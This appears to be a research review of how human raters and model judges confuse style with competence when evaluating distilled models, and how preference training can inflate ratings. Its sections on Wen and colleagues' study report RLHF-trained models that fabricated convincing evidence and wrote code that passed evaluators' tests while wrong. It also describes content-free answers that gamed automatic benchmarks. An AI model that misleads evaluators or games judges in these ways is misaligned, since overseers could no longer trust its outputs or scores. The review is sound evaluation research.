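gap raters see = (teacher's accuracy − student's accuracy) × (r − w)

If a teacher is right 80% of the time and a student 50% of the time, raters who accept 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones will approve 86% of the teacher's answers and 80% of the student's. The 30-point gap in accuracy becomes a 6-point gap in approval. If the raters check more carefully and accept only 20% of wrong answers, they will approve 76% of the teacher's answers and 55% of the student's, a gap of 21 points.

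The ranking can reverse if the student's errors are more convincing than the teacher's. Suppose that the teacher sounds unsure when it is guessing, so raters accept only half of its wrong answers, and that the student always sounds certain, so they accept 85% of its wrong answers. With r still at 90%, raters approve 82% of the teacher's answers and 87.5% of the student's. Collecting more votes would make these percentages more precise but would not correct the ranking.

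### Confident wording

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether tone hides errors. They had five models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with a hidden instruction to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Crowd workers marked the errors in each answer, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. The table gives the percentage of answers in which each group found an error, excluding refusals.

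| Instruction on tone | Factual errors: crowd | Factual errors: researchers | Misrepresents the prompt: crowd | Misrepresents the prompt: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |

Crowd workers reported the most factual errors in the cautious answers and the fewest in the assertive ones, while the researchers found the opposite. In the assertive answers, the researchers found factual errors 11 times as often as the workers did. Instructing the workers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google was evidently not enough to prevent these mistakes.

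The researchers' sample works out to only about 60 answers for each tone, so the assertive answers may not have contained twice as many errors as the cautious ones. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, which left less room for mistakes. But the crowd and the researchers differed on assertive answers by far too much for sample size or length to explain. Another group of workers rated the answers' overall quality, and their ratings correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the answers seemed. Some of that correlation may arise because being good can make an answer sound assertive.

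An answer can seem confident without words like "certainly". In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), 25 participants saw hard questions about capital cities, each with only the opening words of an AI system's reply, and chose whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up later. They relied on nearly 90% of replies with confident openings and about the same share of those with plain openings, such as "The answer is". When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. People will therefore rely on a student model that copies its teacher's flat statements of fact, even if it uses no emphatic language.

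The same work examined human preference data that developers had used to train reward models. Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters had rejected and 4.47% of those they had chosen. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. The raters seem to have disliked hedging more than they liked emphasis. This may be partly reasonable, because in the study, models' hedged answers to multiple-choice questions were right 32% of the time and their emphatic ones 53%. But a rater who marks down all hedging also penalises a model for admitting ignorance.

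A later experiment with 800 crowd workers found that confident wording can discourage people from looking for errors. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each worker one AI-written explanation of a moral judgment about a picture and a short text. The researchers had planted an error in some of the explanations. Workers reported an error in 69% of explanations with a contradiction, 66% of those with invented details and 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of explanations that had none.

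Confident wording reduced workers' odds of reporting an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording. Someone who would otherwise report errors 60% of the time would report them 48% of the time. The estimate covers sound explanations as well as flawed ones, so part of the reduction may be fewer false alarms. Tone barely affected how much workers agreed with the judgment or said they trusted the system. Asking raters how much they trust a model would therefore not reveal that its tone had made them less careful.

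Results on medical advice are more favourable to raters. In *But it sounded confident*, the accuracy of a chatbot's advice affected participants' trust the most, and tone had little effect. Participants often recognised bad advice. However, they tended to find the chatbot confident even when its wording was tentative, so the study may not have tested a large enough difference in tone.

### Longer and more persuasive answers

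*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) examined the effect of explanation length. Its 301 participants read a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The questions came from MMLU and TriviaQA, and few participants knew much about the subjects.

The researchers measured how well participants separated right answers from wrong ones by calculating the probability that a participant would be more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1. Participants who read the models' normal explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so they contained useful information about which answers were doubtful that the explanations did not convey.

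Longer explanations made participants more confident without helping them judge the answers. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure" or "I am not sure". Their judgment improved when the researchers selected explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. People can evidently use expressions of doubt well if those expressions are reliable, but a student model that has learned to sound certain about everything doesn't provide them.

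*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) examined votes from SciArena, a platform for comparing answers to scientific questions, and found that human voters had no reliable preference for longer answers.

Raters can check more when they have the source text or can run the code, but they may still miss many errors. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with answers from 7-billion-parameter models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people are likely to approve.

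In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, who could consult the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests. Participants earned more money for correct verdicts. The researchers used two reward models for reading, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and one on Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, which approximated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

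| Task | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after | Evaluators' verdicts wrong, before | Evaluators' verdicts wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading (QuALITY), reward from judgments of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading (QuALITY), reward from Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming (APPS) | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

False acceptance rose by 24.1 points in the first row and 18.3 in the last, while the models became barely more accurate. In the first row, the evaluators did worse than a coin toss after training. They used the full three minutes on reading questions and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they weren't being lazy. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed the evaluators'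 tests despite being wrong.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Fluri, Chandna and Carroll re-examined that paper's reading experiment. They found that the training code had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model did not see the passage. The model could therefore learn to sound correct, with little chance of learning to answer correctly. When they supplied the full text, used a newer model and let it reason before answering, its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training with the Arena-based reward. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators.

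Wen and colleagues replied, in the version of the critique posted as *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that they had withheld the passage on purpose to imitate raters who have no time to check a long text. They also said that many developers truncate long inputs. The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary training on human feedback makes models more misleading. It has less bearing on how easily people are misled, because the evaluators had the whole passage or could run the program. Even before the models received this training, the evaluators accepted between 30% and 47% of wrong answers.

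### Adjusting a ranking for style

In August 2024, the research group behind Chatbot Arena tried to separate style from substance statistically. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) asked why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low when many users' experience suggested otherwise. It added terms for length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry model:

log odds that A beats B = s_A − s_B + Σ γ_f × Δ_f

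Here s_A and s_B are the models' scores, Δ_f is the difference between the two answers on a feature such as length or the number of headings, and γ_f is the weight that voters seem to give that feature. Fitting the formula estimates all the scores and weights together. The adjusted scores predict which model would win if the two answers had the same length and formatting. After this adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell in the ranking and Claude models rose.

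Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, applied a similar method to 137,113 votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. Bold text had the strongest association with winning of any formatting feature. An answer with one standard deviation more of it than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning, which between otherwise equal models means winning 54% of the time. These are some of the largest changes in rank after they adjusted for formatting:

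| Model | Original rank | Adjusted rank |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Medium (August 2025) | 2 | 15 |
| Mistral Large (December 2025) | 3 | 24 |
| Mistral Small (March 2026) | 9 | 33 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 37 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 | 45 | 27 |
| o4-mini | 76 | 63 |

Models that use a lot of formatting fell in the ranking, and several that write more concisely rose. When the researchers also adjusted for length, vocabulary and sentence structure, 36 of the 116 models moved at least ten places.

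An adjustment like this can also remove credit for real quality. If voters care only about completeness, and answers are longer only when they cover more, longer answers will win more often and the formula will give length a positive weight. A model that writes more complete answers than its rivals will then lose its advantage in the adjusted ranking, because the formula attributes its wins to length. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their adjusted and unadjusted rankings with external benchmarks and found no evidence that the adjusted ones measured capability better. They recommend publishing both.

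Chen, Chiang and Li (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended Arena's adjustment to emoji and to how positive an answer sounds, and warned that a positive tone may go together with good answers. None of these adjustments includes a term for how assertive an answer is, which hid errors in Hosking and colleagues' experiment. Nor can any of them reveal a factual error that a voter missed.

### The Llama 4 episode and Arena since then

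In April 2025, Meta released the open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an Arena score of 1417, second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. That score belonged to an experimental version that Meta had optimised for conversation and the public could not download. Its answers were long and chatty, with many emoji. After users noticed the difference, Arena published more than 2,000 of its comparisons so that people could judge the answers themselves. Arena said Meta should have made clear that the model was customised, and it changed its rules. The version Meta had released to the public ranked about 32nd when Arena tested it.

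The fall of some 30 places shows how much tuning for conversation can affect a model's leaderboard rank. It is unclear how much of the difference was due to style, because Meta did not publish a full account of how the two versions differed.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), published later that month, criticised Arena's rules more broadly. It reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. Private testing inflates scores if a company publishes only its best result. If 27 equally good variants each receive a score with a random error of 10 points (one standard deviation), the highest will on average be about 20 points too high. In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, the critics say they began investigating after noticing that Arena showed their own open model to voters less often than proprietary ones. Arena rejected several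 of the claims as unsupported and said that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience.

Arena began as a side project of two doctoral students and had tested more than 400 models within two years, according to Contrary Research. A company, Arena Intelligence, was running it by 2026. Its voters may also have become more demanding. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) studied voters' standards using the many models on the site that never change, and concluded that those standards had risen. Higher standards improve a ranking only if voters become stricter mainly about wrong answers. If the rates at which they accept right and wrong answers both fall by 10 percentage points, the difference between those rates, r − w, stays the same, and so does the gap voters see between models.

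### Rating designs that help

The simplest improvement is to choose questions on which the models differ. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with the weaker Llama 2 70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. GPT-4 won 97% of comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53% on film recommendations. A student could look equal to its teacher just because most of the prompts were easy.

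Raters also need the knowledge and time to check answers. The experts in the Arena study gave GPT-4-Turbo win rates 6 to 13 points higher than the crowd did. They had subject knowledge, several minutes and a search engine, so we can't tell from the study which helped most. Knowledge alone is not enough, since the programmers in the study by Wen and colleagues still accepted many wrong programs.

Those programmers had a suitable tool but used it on too few cases. In the pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, while the benchmark has about 34. Suppose a wrong program has an 80% chance of passing each test, independently of the others. It would pass three tests 51% of the time, but all 34 only about 0.05% of the time. Evaluators would therefore catch far more errors if they had a prepared set of hard tests to run.

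A checklist can help raters with little extra effort. Hosking and colleagues found that workers' overall scores reflected errors more closely when workers first had to look for specific kinds of error. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* recommends giving raters clear criteria and outside tools for judging an answer's sources.

Developers can also include questions with known answers and use them to measure r and w. They can then work backwards from approval to accuracy:

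a = (approval − w) / (r − w)

With r at 90% and w at 70%, approval rates of 86% and 80% correspond to accuracies of 80% and 50%, which recovers the full gap in the earlier example. The correction also magnifies errors in the approval rate. A 3-point error becomes 15 points when r − w is 20 points, but only about 4 when r − w is 70 points, so careful raters are still worth paying for. Developers must measure w separately for each model, using wrong answers the model itself wrote, because a student with a confident style may make errors that are harder to spot than its teacher's.

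## Whether model judges can tell style from competence

Careful human rating is slow and expensive, so developers often use a judge model to rate answers instead. The judge's prompt contains the question, one or two answers, and instructions on what to look for. The judge returns a score, such as 7 out of 10, or picks the better answer.

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical benchmark, Arena-Hard-Auto, which has 500 questions. For each question, the judge writes its own answer, then compares the tested model's answer with one from GPT-4 on a five-point scale. It compares each pair twice, once in each order, and the Bradley-Terry model turns the 1,000 verdicts into a score.

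Judge models are cheap and fairly consistent. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested five judges released in 2026, which cost $0.31 to $7.28 per thousand comparisons. The experts who rechecked Chatbot Arena's votes would have needed 50 to 83 hours to do a thousand comparisons. The 2026 judges repeated 91–98% of their verdicts when asked the same questions twice, on a varied set of questions.

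Model judges also tend to agree with people. The 2023 paper that introduced the MT-Bench benchmark reported that strong judges agreed with human raters almost as often as the raters agreed with one another. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) found that Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 made the same choice as people in about 83% of MT-Bench comparisons with a clear human preference.

A judge's agreement with human raters is weak evidence of its accuracy if the raters are often wrong. Suppose raters pick the correct answer in 70% of comparisons and a judge agrees with them in 80%. The judge could be right anywhere from 50% of the time, if the raters were right in every disagreement, to 90%, if they were wrong in every one.

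### How judges weigh style against facts

Feuer and colleagues changed Arena-Hard-Auto's prompt so that the judge rated five qualities separately before giving an overall verdict. Most of the models they tested were versions of Llama 3 8B with different fine-tuning. The table shows how closely the models' scores for each quality correlated with their overall scores, averaged over four judges from OpenAI and Anthropic.

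| Quality | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

These figures don't prove that style determined the verdicts. The judge gave all its ratings in one reply, so a good overall impression could have raised several of them together.

In a second experiment, Feuer and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the top-scoring Llama model's answers to be terse, repetitive or sarcastic, without changing any factual claims. For a fourth version, they kept the style and changed one important fact in each answer, for example by turning "always" into "never". GPT-4o-mini then judged each version. The last column shows how each loss would affect a model that started with a score of 40.

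| Change to every answer | Loss of score | A score of 40 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive vocabulary | 8% | 36.8 |
| One important fact wrong | 13% | 34.8 |
| Terse | 63% | 14.8 |
| Sarcastic | 96% | 1.6 |

The judge therefore penalized a sarcastic tone about seven times as heavily as a factual error. The comparison somewhat understates the judge's sensitivity to facts, because one wrong statement may be a small part of a long answer. In the published example, a detailed plan for building a chatbot, the error affects a single line about preparing data. The terse versions also lost tips and explanations, so they differed in content as well as style. Even so, a student that kept its teacher's tone and got one important fact wrong in every answer would have lost little on this benchmark.

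To measure competence directly, Feuer and colleagues combined 19 existing benchmarks into SOS-Bench, which has 152,380 test items with known answers and covers world knowledge, instruction following and safety. They compared models before and after training on preferences. One model's score from the judge rose from 4.3 to 12.4, while its knowledge score fell by 1.0 point and its other two scores rose by less than a point. Another model's judge score rose from 18.0 to 40.8, while its knowledge score fell by 1.8 points and its safety score rose by 5.0.

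Public rankings of eight leading models showed a similar mismatch. Arena-Hard-Auto's scores correlated at 0.81 with Chatbot Arena's human votes, but at only 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of tests that mostly have known answers. LiveBench and HELM correlated at 0.94 with each other. The abstract of *Style Outweighs Substance* says that judges' preferences do not correlate with concrete measures. That is too strong, because with only eight models, an observed correlation of 0.51 is compatible with a true one from about −0.3 to 0.9. The human votes correlated at 0.65 and 0.68 with LiveBench and HELM, so the judge may have been a worse guide to competence than the voters it was meant to imitate.

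### Order, length, citations and tone

Feuer and colleagues used judges from 2023 and 2024. To see whether newer ones do better, Lukassen and colleagues ran tests from CALM, a benchmark of judges' biases, on two older judges and five from 2026. Each test starts with a pair of answers of which one is known to be better. The researchers changed something that should not affect the verdict and asked again. Because judges sometimes change their minds anyway, they calculated

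excess = share of verdicts changed by the alteration − share changed by simply asking again

The table gives the excess per 100 verdicts. In the last row, the judge should have changed its verdict, so the figure is how often it failed to, also corrected for chance.

| Alteration | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Judges of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers swap places | 37 | 21 | 1–6 |
| Padding in the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0–3 |
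| Padding in the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10–19 |
| Invented citation in the worse answer | 13 | 12 | 9–32 |
| Invented citation in the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26–35 |
| Claim that most people prefer the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1–6 |
| Emotional tone in either answer | 17 | 30 | 29–38 |
| Illogical reasoning in the better answer | 35 | 1 | 2–10 |

The order of the answers hardly affects the newer judges, and they usually detect broken reasoning even when the final answer is right. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose padded answers more often, while the 2026 judges chose them less often, even when the padded answer was better. A student model that has learned to write long, repetitive answers might therefore have scored higher with an older judge and lower with a newer one, with no change in its competence.

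Judges' response to citations has reversed in the same way. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored answers that cited a source, while the newer judges disfavor them. The newer judges' response may be reasonable, since the citations were invented and some were implausible. But Feuer and colleagues found that adding real, though not always relevant, references cut a model's score by 49%. The judge's comments often described the references as unnecessary.

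Tone now has the largest effect. The researchers used versions of the answers that GPT-4-Turbo had rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. The 2026 judges chose the better answer 55 to 77 percentage points less often when it had such a tone. Changing the worse answer's tone had little effect, because the judges were already rejecting that answer. Both answers in these pairs were correct and differed mainly in clarity, so an emotional rewrite may have removed the better answer's advantage. Subramanian had two strong models check the rewrites and kept only those that both rated as unchanged in substance. The effect barely changed, but this check doesn't rule out a loss of clarity.

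Other work also found that stronger judges are less biased, but still biased. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter judge changed 32% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places, compared with 12–15% for the much stronger MiniMax models. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested twelve biases and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was still highly susceptible to several.

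When Feuer, Lukassen and their colleagues altered answers, they never added an honest expression of doubt, so their results don't show how much judges penalise hedging. This matters for distillation because a judge that marks down "I'm not sure" would favour a student that has learned to guess confidently.

### Judges that favour their own students

Judge models also tend to prefer their own writing. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 instructions judged by a preview version of GPT-4, ranked that version one place higher than Chatbot Arena's voters did. A one-place difference for one model is slight evidence, but a similar bias could extend to any student that has learned to write like the judge.

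Li, Sun and colleagues tested this with three models that served as both teachers and judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Each teacher answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers then fine-tuned separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B on each teacher's answers. Both were pretrained models with no instruction tuning, so they had not already learned another model's style that way. The judges then compared the students' answers.

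Call two teachers A and B, and their students a and b. W_A(a) is the percentage of comparisons with b that student a wins when A is the judge. The preference leakage score is

½ × [ (W_A(a) − m_a) / m_a + (W_B(b) − m_b) / m_b ]

Here m_a is student a's average win rate over the two judges, and m_b is student b's. If each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins, both averages are 50% and the score is 20%. For evenly matched students, a leakage score of 20% therefore means that changing the judge moves a student's win rate by 20 percentage points, from 40% to 60%.

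| Teachers and judges | Mistral, Arena-Hard | Mistral, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Qwen, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7% | 18.4% | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama and Gemini | 13.1% | 19.8% | 25.4% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −1.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 2.3% |

Every large score involves Gemini, and the formula can't show which judge is responsible. If there are no ties, any wins that judge A adds for student a are wins that it takes from student b, so

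W_A(a) − W_B(a) = W_B(b) − W_A(b)

One biased judge and one fair one would therefore produce a positive score. The results could mean that Gemini favours its own students while the other two judges are fair, or that GPT-4o and Llama have similar preferences.

A separate test by Li, Sun and colleagues used human verdicts as the standard. GPT-4 judged comparisons in which one answer came from a student model, such as Vicuna or Alpaca, trained on the outputs of GPT or a similar OpenAI model. GPT-4's disagreements with people tended to favour the student, and its error rate was 17.8 percentage points higher when people had preferred the other model than when they had preferred the student. This is better evidence that GPT-4 itself was biased, as far as the human verdicts can be trusted.

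The size of the effect depended on how closely the judge was related to the teacher. These figures are averages over the two benchmarks for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Relation between judge and teacher | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The teacher is itself a student of the judge | 19.3–22.3% |
| Two models from one series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
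| An older series from the same company, such as GPT-3.5 | 2.8% |

Using a different model from the same company therefore reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Leakage also grew steadily as the teacher's text made up more of the training data. Preference distillation produced a score of only 5.2%, perhaps because the students never had to reproduce the teacher's sentences.

Several findings suggest the judges were responding to style. Leakage was weakest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and the smallest students in each model family had the highest scores. Li, Sun and colleagues suspect that small models learn mainly recurring surface features, such as format. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style but keep their meaning, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The score for Llama and Gemini fell only from 18.8% to 14.6%,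 so style as the researchers defined it doesn't fully explain the scores.

The judges favoured their own students even though they could identify those students' answers only about as well as by guessing. The answers did contain recognisable traces of the teachers, since a small classifier trained to tell the three teachers' students apart was right 82.4% of the time.

This bias makes it risky to evaluate a student with its teacher or a close relative. The Berkeley study did this when it used GPT-4 to rate ChatGPT's students, and Chi and colleagues did it when they used GPT-4o to grade GPT-5-Chat's students. The simplest precaution is to use a judge from another company. Li, Sun and colleagues also tried to correct GPT-4's verdicts. Paraphrasing the answers did not help, but adjusting the scores with a separate set of examples reduced the difference in error rates from 17.8 to 7.3 percentage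 points.

### Correcting for length

AlpacaEval 2.0 tries to remove the effect of length statistically. It fits a regression to the judge's verdicts, which in simplified form is

log odds that the model wins = θ + δ + φ × tanh(Δ / s)

θ represents the model's quality and δ the difficulty of the question. Δ is how much longer the model's answer is than its rival's, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the weight the judge gives to length. The tanh function stops very long answers from having an unlimited effect. The benchmark then sets Δ to zero and recalculates the win rate. If two models are equally good, φ is 1 and one model's answers are longer by one standard deviation, that model wins 68% of the time before the correction and 50% after it.

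Like Arena's adjustment for style, this correction can take away credit for useful detail. It also can't detect an answer that says nothing. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* that one content-free answer, given to every question, could win 76.9% of AlpacaEval 2.0's comparisons before length control and 86.5% after it, with similarly high scores on Arena-Hard-Auto and MT-Bench. Constant answers containing only self-praise won less than 1%, so the result shows that people can cheat these benchmarks but doesn't show that a student could win by copying an empty style. Newer judges are harder to fool. When Subramanian added a false note to wrong answers saying they had been verified, GPT-5.6 and two recent Claude models reversed at most 2.3% of their correct verdicts.

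RM-Bench measures how elaborate presentation affects judges' accuracy by pairing right and wrong answers in plainer and more elaborate versions. The 2026 judges in Subramanian's study were 8.7 to 19.2 percentage points less accurate when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one than when the right answer was. Elaborate mistakes therefore still mislead them, even though they prefer answers without obvious padding.

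### Helping judges check the answer

A judge that can solve the problem itself relies less on how the answers look. On JudgeBench, which pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one, guessing would score 50%. GPT-5.6 chose correctly 84.4% of the time when it had to answer immediately and 93.1% when it could reason first. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 94.7% with reasoning, while the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 70.1% without it.

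A reference answer can give a weaker judge much of the same benefit. Subramanian tested 14 decision models, which return a probability for each allowed verdict without writing any text. GPT-5.6 first solved each problem, and the decision models only had to check whether an answer agreed with its solution. Eleven of them scored 90–93% on JudgeBench. On RM-Bench, a more elaborate wrong answer lowered the accuracy of one model, Jev, by 12.9 points without a reference solution and by 0.1 points with one.

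References work best when a question has a single right answer. On questions that tested whether a model followed precise instructions, one small decision model picked the best of four answers 50% of the time with a checklist and 28% with a reference. A mistake in the reference would also mislead every judge that used it.

Checklists, or rubrics, replace a general impression with specific questions, such as whether every calculation is correct. On a test of instruction following, they raised the accuracy of four weaker decision models by 8 to 17 points but rarely helped the strongest ones. Listing the criteria may not be enough if the judge still combines them into one verdict, since the judges in the study by Feuer and colleagues also had explicit criteria.

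A judge with tools could run a program or look up a source to check claims that neither a reference nor a checklist covers. It would still need good tests, as the human programmers in the study by Wen and colleagues did.

Adding more judges helps less when they share errors. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* represents shared errors as a correlation between the votes. At a correlation of 0.5, the same majority is right only 81.6% of the time. Judges do seem to share many errors. Lukassen and colleagues found that alterations tended to change the verdicts of decision models and ordinary judge models on the same prompts, with an estimated correlation of 0.95.

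## Whether preference training raises ability or only ratings

In preference distillation, a student model learns from a stronger model's choices between answers. If presentation influences those choices, the student may learn to win comparisons without becoming more accurate. To find out whether this has happened, researchers need to compare the student's chat ratings and its scores on tests with checked answers before and after preference training.

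### Training a student on a stronger model's choices

*Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) was among the first papers to give a complete recipe for training a student by imitation and then on preferences. The researchers first fine-tuned the base model Mistral 7B to imitate about 200,000 conversations written by GPT-3.5. For the preference stage they used UltraFeedback, a set of 64,000 prompts, each with answers from four different models. GPT-4 had scored every answer for qualities such as honesty, helpfulness and following instructions. The researchers took the answer with the highest average score as the winner and picked one of the other three at random as the loser, then trained the student on these pairs by direct preference optimization (DPO).

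Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the method from a common goal in preference training, which is to raise a model's average reward without moving it too far from where it started. Write π₀ for the student just before preference training and π for the student during it. The goal is to maximise

E [ r(x, y) ] − β D( π(· | x) ‖ π₀(· | x) )

Here y is an answer the student samples for prompt x, r is the answer's score in the Bradley-Terry model, and β sets the penalty for moving away from π₀. The exact solution is

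π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new probability of an answer is therefore proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β). Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [ π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

Two answers to the same prompt have the same Z(x), and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so Z(x) cancels. Developers can then train the student directly on a winner y_w and a loser y_l, without a separate reward model:

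L = −log σ( β log [ π(y_w | x) / π₀(y_w | x) ] − β log [ π(y_l | x) / π₀(y_l | x) ] )

The function σ(z) is 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). The loss falls when the student raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's. Pairs the student has already learned to rank by a wide margin have little further effect.

### How a mild preference becomes a fixed habit

When β is small, the exact solution can turn a judge's moderate preference for a style into near-exclusive use of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge prefers a list to ordinary paragraphs 65% of the time when the content is the same. The difference in reward is log(0.65 / 0.35), or about 0.62, and the exact solution multiplies the odds of using a list by exp(0.62/β). A student that used lists in 20% of its answers had odds of 0.25. With β at 1, the odds rise to 0.46, so the student uses lists 32% of the time. With β at 0.1, the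 value Tunstall and colleagues used, the odds rise to about 120, so the student uses lists 99% of the time. Training usually stops before it reaches the exact solution, so 99% is the limit it moves towards and not a forecast.

The same formula rewards correct answers. If the judge picks a right answer over a wrong one 80% of the time, a β of 0.1 multiplies the odds of a right answer by about a million. In principle, the student would then reliably answer even questions it had rarely got right. But a student learns from a limited number of pairs, and a habit such as using lists carries over to new prompts more easily than a fact does, as in imitation.

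In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) measured how little data it takes to make a reward model prefer certain formatting. They made pairs of answers that differed only in formatting. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with a list about 76% of the time and the version with bold text about 90%, counting ties as half. A reward model they trained on data with no lists chose the list version 51% of the time. Adding pairs in which the list won, equal to 0.7% of the data (at most about 500 pairs), raised this to 77.5%.

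Llama 3 8B used more lists and bold text after Zhang and colleagues trained it by DPO with their reward models, even with the reward model whose training data had contained neither. The effect was stronger when Llama kept writing new answers for the reward model to rank. One round of this on 20,000 prompts produced about as much formatting bias as ordinary DPO on 60,000.

Deleting every pair with the unwanted formatting is a poor remedy. It removed 57% of the training data, and the reward model's accuracy on difficult chat comparisons fell from 71% to 64%. Zhang and colleagues got better results by training a reward model to score formatting and quality separately, then using only the quality score. This model's preference for lists fell from 92.5% to 53%, and it was 73% accurate on the difficult comparisons.

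### How much of the gain is length

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B models with PPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses a reward model. To measure how much reward the models had gained without writing more, they grouped answers into 20-token ranges of length and compared rewards before and after training within each group. They also trained models with a reward that depended only on length. The win rates are against the model before preference training.

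| Source of the preferences | Average length in tokens | Reward gain not due to length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People comparing answers to questions | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Votes on technical answers | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Dialogues a model wrote to be helpful or unhelpful | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

Rewarding length alone worked about as well as rewarding what the preference data favoured. OpenAI models judged the comparisons, and Singhal and colleagues warn that these judges may favour longer answers. Such a bias can't fully explain the result, however. On the first dataset, picking the longest of eight answers from the untrained model won only 48% of comparisons, even though those answers were longer than those from the model trained for length. Training for length had apparently also made the writing more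 descriptive.

The researchers then balanced the preference data so that longer answers were preferred no more often than shorter ones. The reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6% on the first dataset, barely better than guessing, from 70% to 61.9% on the technical answers, and from 80% to 73.1% on the dialogues. The last two datasets evidently contained more that a reward model could learn about quality.

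### Ratings and ability before and after training

The Zephyr experiments show why higher ratings are not enough to establish greater ability. One pass of DPO raised the student's score on MT-Bench, which GPT-4 grades out of 10, from 6.64 to 7.00. Its AlpacaEval win rate rose from 85.7% to 86.1%, which is well within the margin of error, although Tunstall and colleagues call the increase large on both benchmarks. After more training, the final model won 90.6%, slightly more than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it was much worse than the leading commercial models at mathematics and coding. GPT-4 also made the preference judgments used in training, and Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that it tends to favour models distilled from it.

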